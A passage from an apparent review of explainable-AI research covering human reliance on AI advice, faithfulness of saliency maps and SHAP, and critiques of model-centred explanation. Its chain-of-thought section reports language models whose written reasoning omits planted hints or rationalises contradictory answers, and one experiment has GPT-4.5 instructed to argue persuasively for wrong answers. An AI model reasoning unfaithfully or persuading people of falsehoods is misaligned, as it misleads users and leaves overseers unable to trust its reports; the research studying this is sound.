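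Part of this advantage may have come from better advice. GPT-4 was right on 16 of the 20 cases when it wrote out its reasoning and on 15 when it gave only a diagnosis. When Spitzer and colleagues adjusted for the correctness of the advice, the advantage remained. When they compared only cases where all versions of the advice were right or all were wrong, they found no significant effect.

Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helped radiologists identify and correct errors, but their figures for wrong diagnoses offer little support for this. Radiologists followed a wrong diagnosis about 30% of the time when it came with faulty reasoning, and 25% to 31% of the time when it came without reasoning. The ranked lists were clearly harmful, as radiologists followed a wrong first choice 63% to 80% of the time.

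Some medical experiments could not have detected whether explanations lead people to follow wrong advice. In *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening*, for example, all the advice was correct, so anything that made people follow the AI more often would improve their accuracy, even if it gave them no useful information.

### Fluent explanations of wrong answers

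Language models can write a convincing case for almost any answer, so researchers have begun to vary how persuasive the explanations are. For *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues recruited 320 people online. Half judged from a short profile whether someone earned more than a certain income, and half judged whether a student would pass a course. Everyone saw a prediction by GPT-4o, which was right in roughly 70% of cases. A quarter saw only the prediction, and the others also read a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive explanation.

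None of the explanations significantly changed people's accuracy, but the neutral ones significantly increased how often people followed the AI. Reliance then seemed to level off or fall as the text became more forceful, perhaps because readers found the extreme versions unconvincing. In further analysis, Marusich and colleagues found that much of the extra reliance was on wrong predictions. People who saw only the prediction were better at telling right predictions from wrong ones.

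This result fits earlier work that Marusich and colleagues cite, in which a language model turned SHAP values into short stories. The stories greatly improved people's understanding of the predictive model's reasoning but did not change how often they agreed with it.

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) compared bare advice with conversation. In the third experiment, 420 psychology students answered questions about science, logic and probability, then received advice on five of them. Some read a single line stating the supposed answer. Others discussed the question for up to five minutes with GPT-4.5, which the researchers had told to argue for an assigned answer and allowed to make things up. The last question was always one the student had answered correctly and with great confidence, and the AI always argued for the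 wrong answer.

The single line changed students' minds 17% of the time, and conversation 42% of the time. Unlike a typical explanation tool, the model was told to persuade, and its arguments did not describe how it had reached its answer. But the experiment shows how much influence reasons can add to a false answer, even among people who started out sure of the right one.

Students could learn to distrust a bad adviser if they found out whether its advice had been right. Half of them saw the correct answer after each question. Among those who had conversations and saw the answers, an AI that had been right four times persuaded 67% of students on the last question, and one that had been wrong four times persuaded 21%. Without feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, a difference that could be due to chance. In the two earlier experiments, Jones and colleagues had found the same pattern on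 questions students were unsure about. Students trusted the AI from the first conversation, and only evidence of its mistakes made them trust it less.

### Combining the experiments

The best-known meta-analysis of people working with AI, *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and 2023. It expressed each result as Hedges' *g*, which is roughly the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the typical spread of scores within a group. A *g* of 0.5 therefore means one group did better by half that spread.

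Vaccaro and colleagues found that people with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64), but worse than either people or AI alone, whichever was better (*g* = −0.23). Whether the AI gave an explanation made no significant difference to either result. They suggested that researchers focus less on explanations and study how to divide tasks between people and AI.

It did matter whether the person or the AI was better at the task. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment that used the same set-up for different tasks. The AI was right 73% of the time on both tasks shown here.

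| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Person with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

People who knew birds well could apparently tell when the AI was wrong, and together they and the AI did better than either did alone. People who were poor at spotting fake reviews were probably also poor at judging when to overrule the AI, and would have done better by always following it.

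The analysis found no overall effect of explanations, but its design limits what we can conclude from that. It compared experiments with explanations to experiments without them, and the two sets of experiments also differed in their tasks, participants and AI systems. It also grouped all kinds of explanation together, so if some helped and others did harm, the average effect could be close to zero.

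A newer analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to find and code experiments with generative AI. By October 2026 it had 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (*g* = −0.35). This time, the improvement over people alone was larger in experiments where the AI gave an explanation.

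That improvement does not show that explanations helped people catch errors. Suppose a loan officer is right 60% of the time on her own and the AI is right 80% of the time. An explanation that persuaded her to accept every recommendation would raise her accuracy by 20 percentage points without her catching any of the AI's mistakes. To rule this out, researchers have to compare people using the AI with the AI alone, and only 171 of the 1,955 results allowed that comparison. Vaccaro and colleagues also describe their findings on explanations as exploratory, because they tested many factors without correcting for the number of tests.

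### When do explanations help?

Explanations most plausibly help when readers can check them against something they can see or already know. A student who reads that one option contradicts the second sentence of a passage can check that sentence. Someone who reads that a pupil will fail because of his absences can confirm the absences, but not that they will make him fail. This would explain why written explanations helped with the logic questions but not with the predictions about pupils and incomes.

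Similar past cases may be easier to check than lists of important inputs. According to *Beyond Proxy Metrics* (2026), Chen and colleagues compared the two kinds of explanation on tables of data and on texts, and only the similar cases improved people's overall performance. In Buçinca and colleagues' food experiments, people also caught more of the AI's errors with similar plates than with ingredient lists. People can see when two plates of food are not much alike, but a list of ingredients gives them less to disagree with.

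Other results show that being able to check an explanation is not enough. The clinicians in Jabbour's experiment had heat maps with visible faults and the training to recognise them, but still followed the biased models. In the logic experiment, students could compare the experts' explanations with the same passages, yet did far better with the AI's explanations. The idea fits many of the results, but no experiment described here tested it directly by varying how easy an explanation was to check while keeping the task, the AI and the amount of text the same.

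Feedback may be a second condition for explanations to help. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, checked whether participants in the 74 papers from the 2024 meta-analysis learned the correct answer after each case. Only ten papers included this feedback. When people had explanations but no feedback, the person and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone (*g* = −0.31). When people had both explanations and feedback, the pair tended to do better (*g* = 0.30). Without explanations, feedback made no clear difference.

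Berger and colleagues suggest that feedback teaches people when an AI's explanations are a sign that it is right. But the favourable figure comes from only 24 results, and its margin of error includes zero. None of the 74 papers compared people who received feedback with people who did not, so other differences between the studies could be responsible. The experiment by Marusich and colleagues is also evidence against a simple version of the idea, because participants learned the correct answer after each of their 20 decisions and the explanations still did not improve their accuracy.

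Lending would be a hard case on both counts. A loan officer can check that an applicant has two late payments, but she cannot tell from the file whether they should outweigh an income of 30,000 euros. Feedback on approved loans is slow, because applicants may take years to repay or default. There is usually no feedback on refusals, because nobody finds out whether the applicant would have repaid.

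## Do explanations tell the truth about the model?

An explanation can fail because people misread or ignore it, or because it is wrong about the model. Faithfulness to the model is hard to check, because anyone who already knew what the model computes would hardly need the explanation. Researchers therefore use indirect tests, and some popular explanation methods have done badly on them. More recently, researchers have asked when an explanation can reveal anything about a complex model at all.

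### Heat maps of scrambled networks

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested whether heat maps depend on what a network has learned. They replaced the learned parameters of image classifiers with random numbers, layer by layer, starting at the output end. A faithful map should change as a result. Maps made from plain gradients, which measure how fast the output changes as each pixel changes, did change, as did maps from GradCAM. Maps from Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM hardly changed.

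In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the training images and trained networks to memorise the wrong answers. These networks had not learned what a handwritten zero looks like, but Guided Backpropagation still produced a map that marked most of the zero as relevant.

Some methods gave mixed results. The Integrated Gradients map still showed the recognizable shape of a bird after several of the model's layers had been scrambled, although the pixels that counted for and against the label had changed completely. Someone judging by eye could easily have mistaken the map for a real explanation.

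*Sanity Checks* may have been too harsh on Guided Backpropagation. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) repeated the tests on images that contained several objects, only one of which determined the label. On these images, both plain and guided backpropagation highlighted that object, and their maps differed visibly from those of a random network. *Revisiting Sanity Checks* still accepts the principle behind the tests.

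### When methods disagree

Data scientists often run several explanation methods on the same prediction. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists who used such methods at work, and 21 had seen the methods disagree. They expected the methods to agree on which inputs mattered most, in what order and in which direction, though not to produce the same numbers. One data scientist had seen a bankruptcy count towards a loan refusal in one explanation and against the refusal in another.

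Krishna and colleagues then compared six methods on four datasets. The methods disagreed more about German loan applicants, described by twenty inputs, than about American criminal defendants, described by seven. For news articles, most pairs of methods put fewer than 10% of the top eleven words in the same position. For images, LIME and a version of SHAP ranked whole regions almost identically, but two other methods produced practically unrelated rankings of single pixels.

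Two explanation methods can disagree and both be right, because they measure different things. For the imaginary bank's applicant with an income of 60,000 euros and no late payments, LIME gives late payments a value of −1 because each one would lower her score by a point. SHAP gives them +1 because having none puts her a point above the average applicant.

When explanations of a neural network conflict, there is no formula for deciding which is right, and practitioners have no agreed way to choose. Krishna and colleagues showed 25 people conflicting explanations of a network's predictions, and in 86% of the responses people either used an arbitrary rule, such as choosing a favourite method, or said they had no way to decide. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that explanation methods agree about them more often. That would spare engineers some confusion,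 but the methods could still agree on a wrong answer.

Even a single method has trouble ranking correlated inputs. Suppose people with higher incomes also pay higher rents, and the bank trains its network twice. The two networks are equally accurate, but the first relies mostly on income and the second mostly on rent. A faithful ranking of the inputs would have to change between networks, and one that stayed the same would be wrong about at least one network unless it left income and rent tied. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete (with no ties) in such circumstances. The bank could still report the tie, so an auditor would at least know that the data don't determine which input matters more.

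### Why SHAP can be no better than guessing

In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) asked whether a feature attribution lets someone work out what the model would do if an input changed. They studied methods, including SHAP and Integrated Gradients, that meet two conditions. First, the contributions must add up to the difference between the output and the average output. Second, if the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each input, each input's contribution must depend only on its own function.

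A model with a single input shows what goes wrong. The first condition then leaves SHAP no choice about the contribution φ:

$$\phi=f(x)-\mathbb{E}[f(X)]$$

Suppose a bank's model scores applicants on income alone, and one applicant scores 1 when the average is 3. The SHAP value for her income is 1 − 3 = −2. This value would be the same whether a slightly higher income would raise or lower her score, because it is calculated only from her current score and the average.

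Bilodeau and colleagues proved that this problem persists with many inputs if the model is flexible enough, as neural networks generally are. Whatever the model does near the applicant, one can change its behaviour far away from her to produce any chosen SHAP value. One therefore can't infer from the SHAP value alone how the model behaves near her.

They state the consequence in terms of a test. Suppose someone uses SHAP values to judge whether raising an input would raise or lower the output. Let *sensitivity* be her chance of being right about a model in which the output falls, and *specificity* her chance of being right about one in which it rises, each taken for the model on which she does worst. Then

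$$\text{sensitivity}+\text{specificity}\le 1$$

Tossing a coin gives 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, so SHAP guarantees her nothing better.

This is a worst-case result, and attributions might be more reliable on real networks than on the ones in the proof. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets. They moved one input at a time by up to 10% of its range, reran the network, and compared the change in output with the attributions. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to chance at predicting whether the input had much effect and in which direction. LIME and gradients could do better on simple tables of data, but no method did much better than chance on images.

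People have drawn the conclusions that the theorem rules out. Bilodeau and colleagues cite clinical trial research in which researchers treated Shapley values near zero as evidence that certain entry requirements had no effect on the estimated survival benefit, but effects that cancel out can also produce a value of zero.

One recommendation is to test the model directly. To find out whether an extra 5,000 euros of income would help an applicant, the bank can change the income in her file and run the model again. The answers are correct, but someone has to choose the questions, and many questions take many runs. Another approach is to score related inputs together. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) shows that when inputs are correlated, ordinary attributions can fail even for very simple functions, while attributions to groups of inputs can succeed.

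### When an explanation narrows anything down

Bilodeau and colleagues' main theorem covers one family of methods. Günther and colleagues prove related results for gradients, SHAP, anchors and counterfactuals, using a single definition of what it means to learn something from an explanation.

They begin with what the recipient knows in advance, which they represent as a set of functions, 𝓕. If she knows only that the bank uses a decision tree, 𝓕 contains every possible decision tree. She then learns the model's output *f*(*x*₀) for her own case *x*₀ and can rule out every function that would have given a different output. After that she receives an explanation 𝓔 and can rule out every function that would have produced a different explanation. The functions left at each stage are

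$$\begin{aligned}
\mathcal{F}_{\text{predict}}&=\{g\in\mathcal{F}: g(x_0)=f(x_0)\}\\
\mathcal{F}_{\text{explain}}&=\{g\in\mathcal{F}_{\text{predict}}: \mathcal{E}(g,x_0)=\mathcal{E}(f,x_0)\}
\end{aligned}$$

An explanation is *non-trivial* if it rules out at least one function that the decision alone does not. A letter that only repeats the decision is perfectly faithful but trivial.

An explanation can rule out one function and still give little information about the model. A decision tree's output is flat between jumps, so its slope is zero almost everywhere. An applicant who learns that the slope is zero in her own case can rule out trees that jump at exactly her income, but she learns nothing about how the model treats anyone else.

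Günther and colleagues therefore add a stricter requirement. Pick some other applicants at random and list every combination of outputs that the functions in 𝓕<sub>predict</sub> could give them. An explanation is *informative* if there is some chance that the functions in 𝓕<sub>explain</sub> can't produce all of those combinations. In symbols, with *S* for the random sample and a vertical bar for the outputs on that sample,

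$$\Pr_S\bigl(\mathcal{F}_{\text{explain}}|_S\subsetneq\mathcal{F}_{\text{predict}}|_S\bigr)>0$$

An informative explanation thus narrows down how the model can behave on other inputs, beyond what the prediction already tells.

A function of one variable illustrates the difference. Suppose its value at some point is 1, and the explanation gives its slope there, which is 2. If the recipient knows only that the function is differentiable, meaning that it has a slope everywhere, the value 0.1 further on could be anything. Extending the slope gives an estimate of 1 + 2 × 0.1 = 1.2, but the function may bend sharply just after that point.

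Now suppose she also knows that the second derivative, which measures how fast the slope changes, never exceeds 1 in size. The most the function can stray from the straight line is then ½ × 0.1² = 0.005, so

$$1.195\le f(x_0+0.1)\le 1.205$$

She needed both the slope and the limit on bending to learn anything about this value. The limit alone wasn't enough, since a straight line of any steepness satisfies it.

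A limit on the slope itself isn't enough. If she knows that the slope never exceeds 10 in size, she can already tell from a prediction of 1 that the value 0.1 further on must lie between 0 and 2. Learning that the slope at the starting point is 2 doesn't rule out any value strictly between those limits.

The other methods follow the same pattern. The table gives the main results, which concern exact explanations of models that use tables of data.

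| Explanation | Uninformative if the recipient knows only that the model is | Informative if |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | a differentiable function, even one with a limit on its slope | the slope is limited and can't change too fast |
| SHAP | a decision tree of any depth | the tree's depth has a known limit |
| Anchor with less than 100% precision | a decision tree of any depth | the tree's depth has a known limit |
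| Anchor with 100% precision | – | the model is a decision tree, however deep |
| Counterfactual that may not be the nearest | a continuous function or a decision tree of any depth | the tree's depth has a known limit, or the output can't change too fast and the recipient also gets the counterfactual's score |
| Nearest counterfactual | – | the model is a continuous function or a decision tree, however deep |

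An applicant's SHAP values depend on the model's average output and on its outputs for cases that share at least one value with that applicant. A tree of unlimited depth can put each of the other applicants in a tiny region of its own and give each any output without changing the first applicant's SHAP values. A tree at most four levels deep has no more than 2⁴ = 16 regions, too few to isolate every applicant in a large dataset.

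An anchor with a precision of 95% allows exceptions but doesn't identify them, so any person who meets its conditions might be one. The imaginary bank's anchor has a precision of 100%, so everyone who meets its conditions gets the same outcome.

A counterfactual explanation gives the model's decision for one altered case. An applicant may learn that she would have got the loan with an income of 40,000 euros, but a sufficiently irregular model could still refuse her at 41,000. If the bank can guarantee that this is the nearest approved case, she also learns that the model would refuse every case closer to her own. Most software for generating counterfactuals searches for a nearby case but doesn't guarantee that it is the nearest.

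Günther and colleagues show that where one explanation is uninformative, any finite number of explanations is too, although for anchors they prove this only when the rules don't overlap. The models in their proofs are flexible enough to fit every explanation received so far and still behave in any way elsewhere.

### How much do the theorems matter in practice?

Banks are unlikely to use a decision tree with a separate leaf for each customer, so an applicant who is told that 40,000 euros would be enough can reasonably expect that 41,000 would be too. Günther and colleagues count only what she can exclude with certainty, and they leave a probabilistic version to future work. But her expectation depends on the assumption that the model treats similar people similarly, and the explanation gives her no grounds for that assumption.

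Their standard is also lenient in one respect, because an explanation counts as informative even if it narrows down the model's possible behaviour only in a tiny region around the applicant. Günther and colleagues therefore describe informativeness as necessary for a useful explanation but far from sufficient.

The obvious remedy is to supply the missing knowledge, such as how deep the bank's decision tree is or how stable the slope is around the applicant's case. In the abstract for a NeurIPS talk (2026), Ulrike von Luxburg, one of the researchers, suggests adding "concrete, valid interpretations" to explanations. The imaginary bank might tell an applicant, "Anyone with your record and an income of at least 40,000 euros would be approved." Checking such a guarantee takes one line of arithmetic for the bank's formula but may be difficult for a large neural network.

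Whoever supplies an explanation can also manipulate it, but the theorems apply just as much to a bank that is trying to be honest.

### Dead salmon inside the network

Explanations based on inputs and outputs might fail because they ignore what happens in between. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) extends the worry to methods that examine a network's internal parts. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and ran a standard analysis. The analysis tested so many places in the salmon's brain that, by chance, the signals in some of them appeared to match the emotions in the photographs.

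Probing, a common method of studying networks, can go wrong in a comparable way. A researcher records the numbers inside a network while it processes text, then trains a simple classifier to recover some property from them, such as whether a film review is favourable. The classifier's success is not enough to show that the network has learned to work out the property. *Dead Salmons* reports a test on BERT, an older language model, and on 100 copies of BERT with random parameters. The classifier did better than guessing at every layer of the trained model, but the difference between its results and those of classifiers trained on the random copies was not statistically significant at any layer.

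This is probably because the words themselves carry much of the information, and some of it survives even random layers. Trained layers still did better in some tests. BERT's middle layers beat the random copies on a word's part of speech, and another language model's final layers contained more information about where places are located than random layers did.

Besides chance, another difficulty is that several explanations may fit a network equally well. In a tiny example from *Dead Salmons*, the input is 0 or 1, two internal units A and B both copy it, and the output is 1 if either unit is 1. A researcher who switches B off finds that A alone reproduces the output and may conclude that A is the mechanism, while someone who switches A off may conclude the same about B. The two explanations are equally simple, so preferring the simpler one doesn't help.

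The researcher can settle the question by keeping the input at 0 and forcing each unit to 1 in turn. Forcing A to 1 makes the output 1, but the explanation that includes only B predicts 0, so it is wrong. Forcing B to 1 likewise rules out the explanation that includes only A. The explanation that includes both units passes both tests. In a network with billions of parameters, however, nobody knows in advance which interventions will distinguish the candidate explanations.

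*Dead Salmons* proposes treating explanations as statistical estimates. A researcher would state which questions the explanation is meant to answer, what kinds of explanation she considered and how she measures error. She would report how uncertain the result is, and if several explanations fit equally well, she would report them all. She would also run the same analysis on randomised networks. If *k* of *B* random networks do at least as well as the real one, the estimated *p*-value is

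$$\hat p=\frac{1+k}{1+B}$$

When none of 20 random networks does as well, the p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048, just under the usual 5% threshold. *Rethinking Explainable Machine Learning as Applied Statistics* (2024) had already made a similar case for post-hoc explanations.

Some engineers would rather judge an explanation by whether it helps with a practical task. *Dead Salmons* largely agrees, but says a practical benchmark needs the same comparison with a random network, which might also score well. The paper makes an exception for exploratory work, where the aim is to form hypotheses.

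### Do language models report their real reasons?

Many language models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before answering. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, points out that this reasoning need not be a record of how the model reached its answer. The model generates both the reasoning and the answer as text, and the reasoning can leave out something that influenced the answer.

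Miles Turpin and colleagues demonstrated this in 2023. According to *Lie to Me* (2026), they added irrelevant cues to questions, for example by arranging the worked examples so that the correct answers followed a positional pattern. The cues systematically changed the models' answers but never appeared in the written reasoning.

Researchers have since turned this into a standard test. They ask a model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is C." If the model switches to C, the hint almost certainly influenced it, and they check whether its reasoning mentions this influence. In Anthropic's 2025 study, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning did so in 25% of such cases and DeepSeek-R1's in 39%. Both models were trained to reason at length. According to *Lie to Me*, an earlier comparison found reasoning models considerably more faithful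 than ordinary ones, but it tested only one type of hint.

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. A model might use the professor's opinion to decide which option to examine first, then find a real argument for that option and answer because of it. Its account would be incomplete, but every step in it would have contributed to the answer. However, someone trying to detect improper influence most needs to know the part that was left out.

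Planted hints are also artificial. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild* (Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues, 2025) looked for contradictions on ordinary questions instead. A model might answer "yes" when asked whether X is larger than Y, and "yes" again when asked whether Y is larger than X, with a plausible argument each time. At least one of those arguments must be a rationalisation. The first version of the paper reported that Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered 16.3% of question pairs unfaithfully, ChatGPT-4o 7.0% and DeepSeek-R1 5.3%, but a later version reported much lower rates for leading models.

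Researchers also tamper with the reasoning to see whether the answer changes. In *Decorative Chain-of-Thought*, Saffarini (2026) inserted errors, such as an altered sum or a swapped fact, into the reasoning of eleven leading models. In roughly a fifth of trials, the answer stayed the same, even though the model could repeat the corrupted reasoning on request. In 2025, Weiyan Shi and colleagues found that 30% to 60% of the reasoning steps in open models had minimal effect on their answers to mathematics questions (reported in Quanta Magazine, 2026).

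These tests can understate how much a model's written reasoning contributes to its answer. A model that keeps its answer despite a false step may have corrected the error without writing the correction down. A step that double-checks an earlier result can be part of the reasoning, yet it doesn't change the answer if that result was right. But neither possibility means that the written text is a complete record of the reasoning.

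*Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) measured unfaithful reasoning as how far a model's answer depended on steps other than those that should logically support it. The model tended to be less certain of answers with more unfaithful reasoning, but there was no consistent relationship between unfaithfulness and whether the answers were correct. A person who checks only the answer could therefore miss unfaithful reasoning.

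Defenders of written explanations instead ask whether reading one helps predict what the model will do next. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) describes a forward-simulation test in which a second language model, rather than a person, makes the prediction. The first model answers a question, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and explains its answer. The second then predicts the first model's answer for a similar patient, with or without the explanation. The explanations improved the predictions for every model tested. A model's own explanations also contained information that an outside observer could not supply, which suggests they reflect something real about how it works.

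*Would this change your answer?* (2026) checks explanations by altering the prompt and seeing whether the model's behaviour changes. It found many new cases of unfaithful reasoning without planted hints, as well as choices that could not be predicted from the reasoning. But tools for reading the model's internal workings did not improve predictions based on the conversation alone. Written reasoning may therefore be the best evidence available, even if it is incomplete and sometimes false.

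### Wrong but useful

Even severe critics accept that flawed explanations have uses. Afroogh and colleagues have doubts about post-hoc explanations but grant that they help with debugging. Günther and colleagues say that their results do not make explanations useless for exploring data or finding faults in code. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* treats explanations as signals to use alongside other checks.

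Suppose an auditor suspects that one of a model's 200 inputs is a stand-in for race. If she tests ten inputs at random, she has a 5% chance of including the right one. If she instead tests the ten that an explanation method ranks highest, and those include the right one half the time, she is ten times more likely to find it, even though the method is often wrong. Checking a false lead takes only a few extra runs of the model.

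This defence doesn't cover every method. A heat map that stays the same when someone scrambles the network can't help an engineer find a fault in what the network learned. The defence also assumes that the user can test what the explanation suggests, but a refused applicant has no copy of the model to rerun. If she spends a year raising her income because of a misleading explanation, she will find out only when the bank refuses her again.

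## Why do critics say that explaining the model is not enough?

Suppose the imaginary bank solved all of these problems, so that its explanation matched its formula exactly and the refused applicant understood it fully. Critics of explainable AI argue that she would still be missing much of the reason for the refusal.

The critics see the bank's decision as the product of the whole sociotechnical system around the formula. If changing another part of that system would have changed the decision, that part is one reason for the decision, and an explanation of the model alone leaves it out. They add that many aims of explanation, such as holding someone accountable, depend on the missing parts.

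### What a perfect explanation of the score leaves out

The applicant earns 30,000 euros and has two late payments, so her score is 1. A perfect explanation of that score would still leave several questions unanswered.

| Part of the system | What the explanation omits |
|---|---|
| The cut-off | Who set it at 2, and why. With a cut-off of 1, the bank would have approved her |
| The payment records | Who reported the late payments, and whether they were right. If one report was a mistake, her true score is 2 |
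| The loan officer | Whether she may override the score, and what happens to officers who do |
| The choice of inputs | Why the bank counts late payments but ignores savings |
| The complaints office | Who can correct a mistake, and how long it takes |

A counterfactual explanation identifies a change that would have led to a different outcome. A higher income would have done so, but so would a lower cut-off or different payment records. Counterfactual methods normally vary only the model's inputs, so they leave out the bank's own choices.

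An explanation can leave things out, but by Strevens's standard only things that make no difference to the result. The bank's cut-off and its rules for overriding scores do make a difference. The bank could answer much of the criticism by adding a page about them. SHAP and LIME cannot produce that page because they work only with a model's inputs and outputs, so someone at the bank would have to research and write it.

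### Five abstraction traps

A well-known version of the critique comes from research on fairness in machine learning. In *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*, Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019) begin with abstraction, the computer science practice of describing a system by its inputs and outputs and ignoring everything else. They argue that fairness is a property of social and legal systems such as criminal justice, so treating it as a property of a model is a category error. They describe five traps that result from this error. Their main example is the risk score that judges see when deciding whether to release a defendant before trial.

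In the *framing trap*, designers model too little of the system. A vendor might guarantee that its risk score treats racial groups equally as long as courts follow its thresholds, but judges follow them only some of the time. Suppose the score recommends detaining 30% of defendants in each of two groups. If judges accept every recommendation for one group and override half of those for the other, they detain 30% of the first group and 15% of the second.

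Designers fall into the *portability trap* when they move a tool to a setting it does not suit. Selbst and colleagues cite the anthropologist Madeleine Akrich, who studied light bulbs and generators that engineers in France had developed for West Africa. The equipment failed there because the engineers had not considered how villages might share a generator or how people paid for electricity. LIME is designed to be portable, but an explanation that helps an engineer debug a text classifier may be useless to a loan officer.

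The *formalism trap* means replacing a social concept with a formula. Firing someone because of her race is illegal, but firing her for another reason may be legal. A measure based only on outcomes cannot distinguish the two cases, because the outcome is the same. Formulas can also conflict. Journalists at ProPublica judged a risk score called COMPAS unfair because its error rates differed between groups, while its maker called it fair because its accuracy was the same for each group. Mathematics cannot determine which measure a court should use.

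The *ripple effect trap* is failing to anticipate how a technology will change the people around it. Judges may defer to a score for the risk of reoffending because it looks rigorous, or resist it as an intrusion. The score may also lead them to give more weight at sentencing to keeping dangerous people in custody, which is only one of at least seven recognised purposes of punishment. Explanations had a ripple effect on a small scale in the experiments where they made people accept more of an AI's recommendations, including wrong ones.

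Finally, designers fall into the *solutionism trap* if they never ask whether the best solution involves technology. Researchers who start with a model and try to explain it have skipped that question.

Some of these traps apply to explainable AI better than others. People disagree about what fairness is partly because they have different political values. Whether a loan officer can predict a model's next output is a much less political question, and a formula can measure it reasonably well. But the framing and ripple effect traps matter for almost any explanation that someone uses at work.

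Selbst and colleagues concede that designers who tried to model everyone connected with a system would lose the benefits of abstraction. They recommend including at least one technical and one social element, and stating which parts of the system the analysis covers. For the bank, that could mean studying both the formula and the officers who apply it.

### Seeing a system without being able to change it

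*Seeing without knowing* (Ananny and Crawford, 2018) argues that seeing how a system works does not guarantee that anyone understands it or can govern it. The paper therefore rejects the assumption behind demands to open the "black box", that such visibility is enough to hold someone accountable for the system. It sets out ten limitations of transparency and recommends looking across a system, at the connections between its people and its technology, and not only inside it.

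Suppose the applicant can prove that one of her late payments is an error. She knows from the formula that correcting the record would raise her score to 2. But if the firm that reported the payment ignores her letters, and the bank accepts corrections only from that firm, knowing this will not get her the loan.

boyd (2016), in *Transparency ≠ Accountability*, had already warned that "algorithmic transparency creates false hope". In remarks prepared for a meeting at the European Parliament, she argued that it was technically untenable and obscured the real political questions. The example of the late payment supports a weaker conclusion. Knowing the formula was not enough, but without it the applicant could not have known that the error had cost her the loan.

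### The gap between the tool and the work

Another part of the problem is the sociotechnical gap, the difference between what people in a setting need and what the technology can support. Mark Ackerman, who studied software for group work, named it in 2000. The gap tends to persist because people's needs are fluid and nuanced, while software is rigid.

In *Charting the Sociotechnical Gap in Explainable AI*, Ehsan, Saha and colleagues (2023) describe such a gap at a large technology company they call SalesCorp. The company had invested $5 million in Kuro, an AI system that recommended prices for deals typically worth between $500,000 and $2 million. Kuro was 90% accurate and displayed its confidence and the three inputs that mattered most. Yet only 10% of the sellers used it, and 2% of those found it useful.

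One of the researchers worked with the company for a year to find out why. Less experienced sellers saw the system as "godlike" and felt unable to disagree with it, so they avoided it. More experienced sellers thought they knew better than the system. Sellers who overrode a price had to go through audits and escalations, and new sellers didn't know which changes were acceptable. Kuro was also built for one person, but a team of about five usually served each client. A more faithful list of the top three inputs would not have solved any of these problems.

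Use rose to 87% after the company began showing sellers what their colleagues had done with Kuro's recommendations, and why. The comparison covers only one company, before and after the change, so a year of attention from researchers and managers may have contributed. Higher use also does not show that the sellers set better prices.

Another of their cases involved a prototype that analysed the Facebook posts of consenting patients to help clinicians follow their mental health. Clinicians wanted to know whether the posts reflected patients' real lives, and they worried that patients who knew about the tool would censor themselves. Explaining how the model processed a post could not resolve either concern.

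*A Survey on Human-Centered Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2025), which covers systems that help doctors make decisions, applies Ackerman's idea to medicine. It concludes that a system with explanations may close the gap no better than a system without them or the basic reasoning doctors already use. The experiments in which heat maps added little to doctors' accuracy are consistent with this.

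### Does the explanation lie in the model?

Other critics question the assumption that a model contains an explanation for researchers to extract. *Human-centered Explainable AI* (Ehsan and Riedl, 2020) bases this criticism on *critical technical practice*, a method that the AI researcher Phil Agre set out in the 1990s. The method has four steps: identify a field's central assumptions, notice what they marginalise, make that central, and build technology around it. Agre applied it to AI research that treated thinking as the manipulation of abstract models, and drew attention to how agents with bodies act in particular situations.

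Ehsan and Riedl question the assumption in explainable AI that explainability is a property of the model. They ask whether the "ability" in "explainability" belongs to the model, the person, or both together. They also question the assumption that an explanation should persuade people to accept an output. In one of their examples, an AI system decides the order in which hospital radiologists review cases. Because the system could rank an emergency too low, they suggest that explanations might do better to encourage reasonable doubt.

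Their own experiments reveal a risk in shifting attention from the model to the person. They recorded 60 people explaining their moves in *Frogger*, a game about getting a frog across a road and a river, and trained a network on these remarks to produce reasons for an AI player's moves. One version of the network used only the area around the frog that the AI player based its moves on, and the other used the whole screen. People tended to prefer the second version's more detailed reasons, although these could mention things that had no part in those moves. Judging explainability only by the audience would therefore favor the less faithful version.

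*Emergent, not Immanent* (Morreale, Serrà and Mitsufuji, 2026) goes further, drawing on the philosopher Karen Barad. Barad built on the physicist Niels Bohr's interpretation of quantum experiments. In one such experiment, particles sent one at a time through two slits build up a striped pattern on a screen, but the pattern disappears if the experimenter measures which slit each particle went through. Bohr concluded that what physicists observe depends on the apparatus. Barad generalized this, claiming that observers, instruments and the things they observe take shape together.

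Applied to AI, this means that no explanation lies hidden in the model, waiting for someone to find it. Explanations emerge when particular people examine a model with particular tools in a particular context. Morreale and colleagues express the idea as

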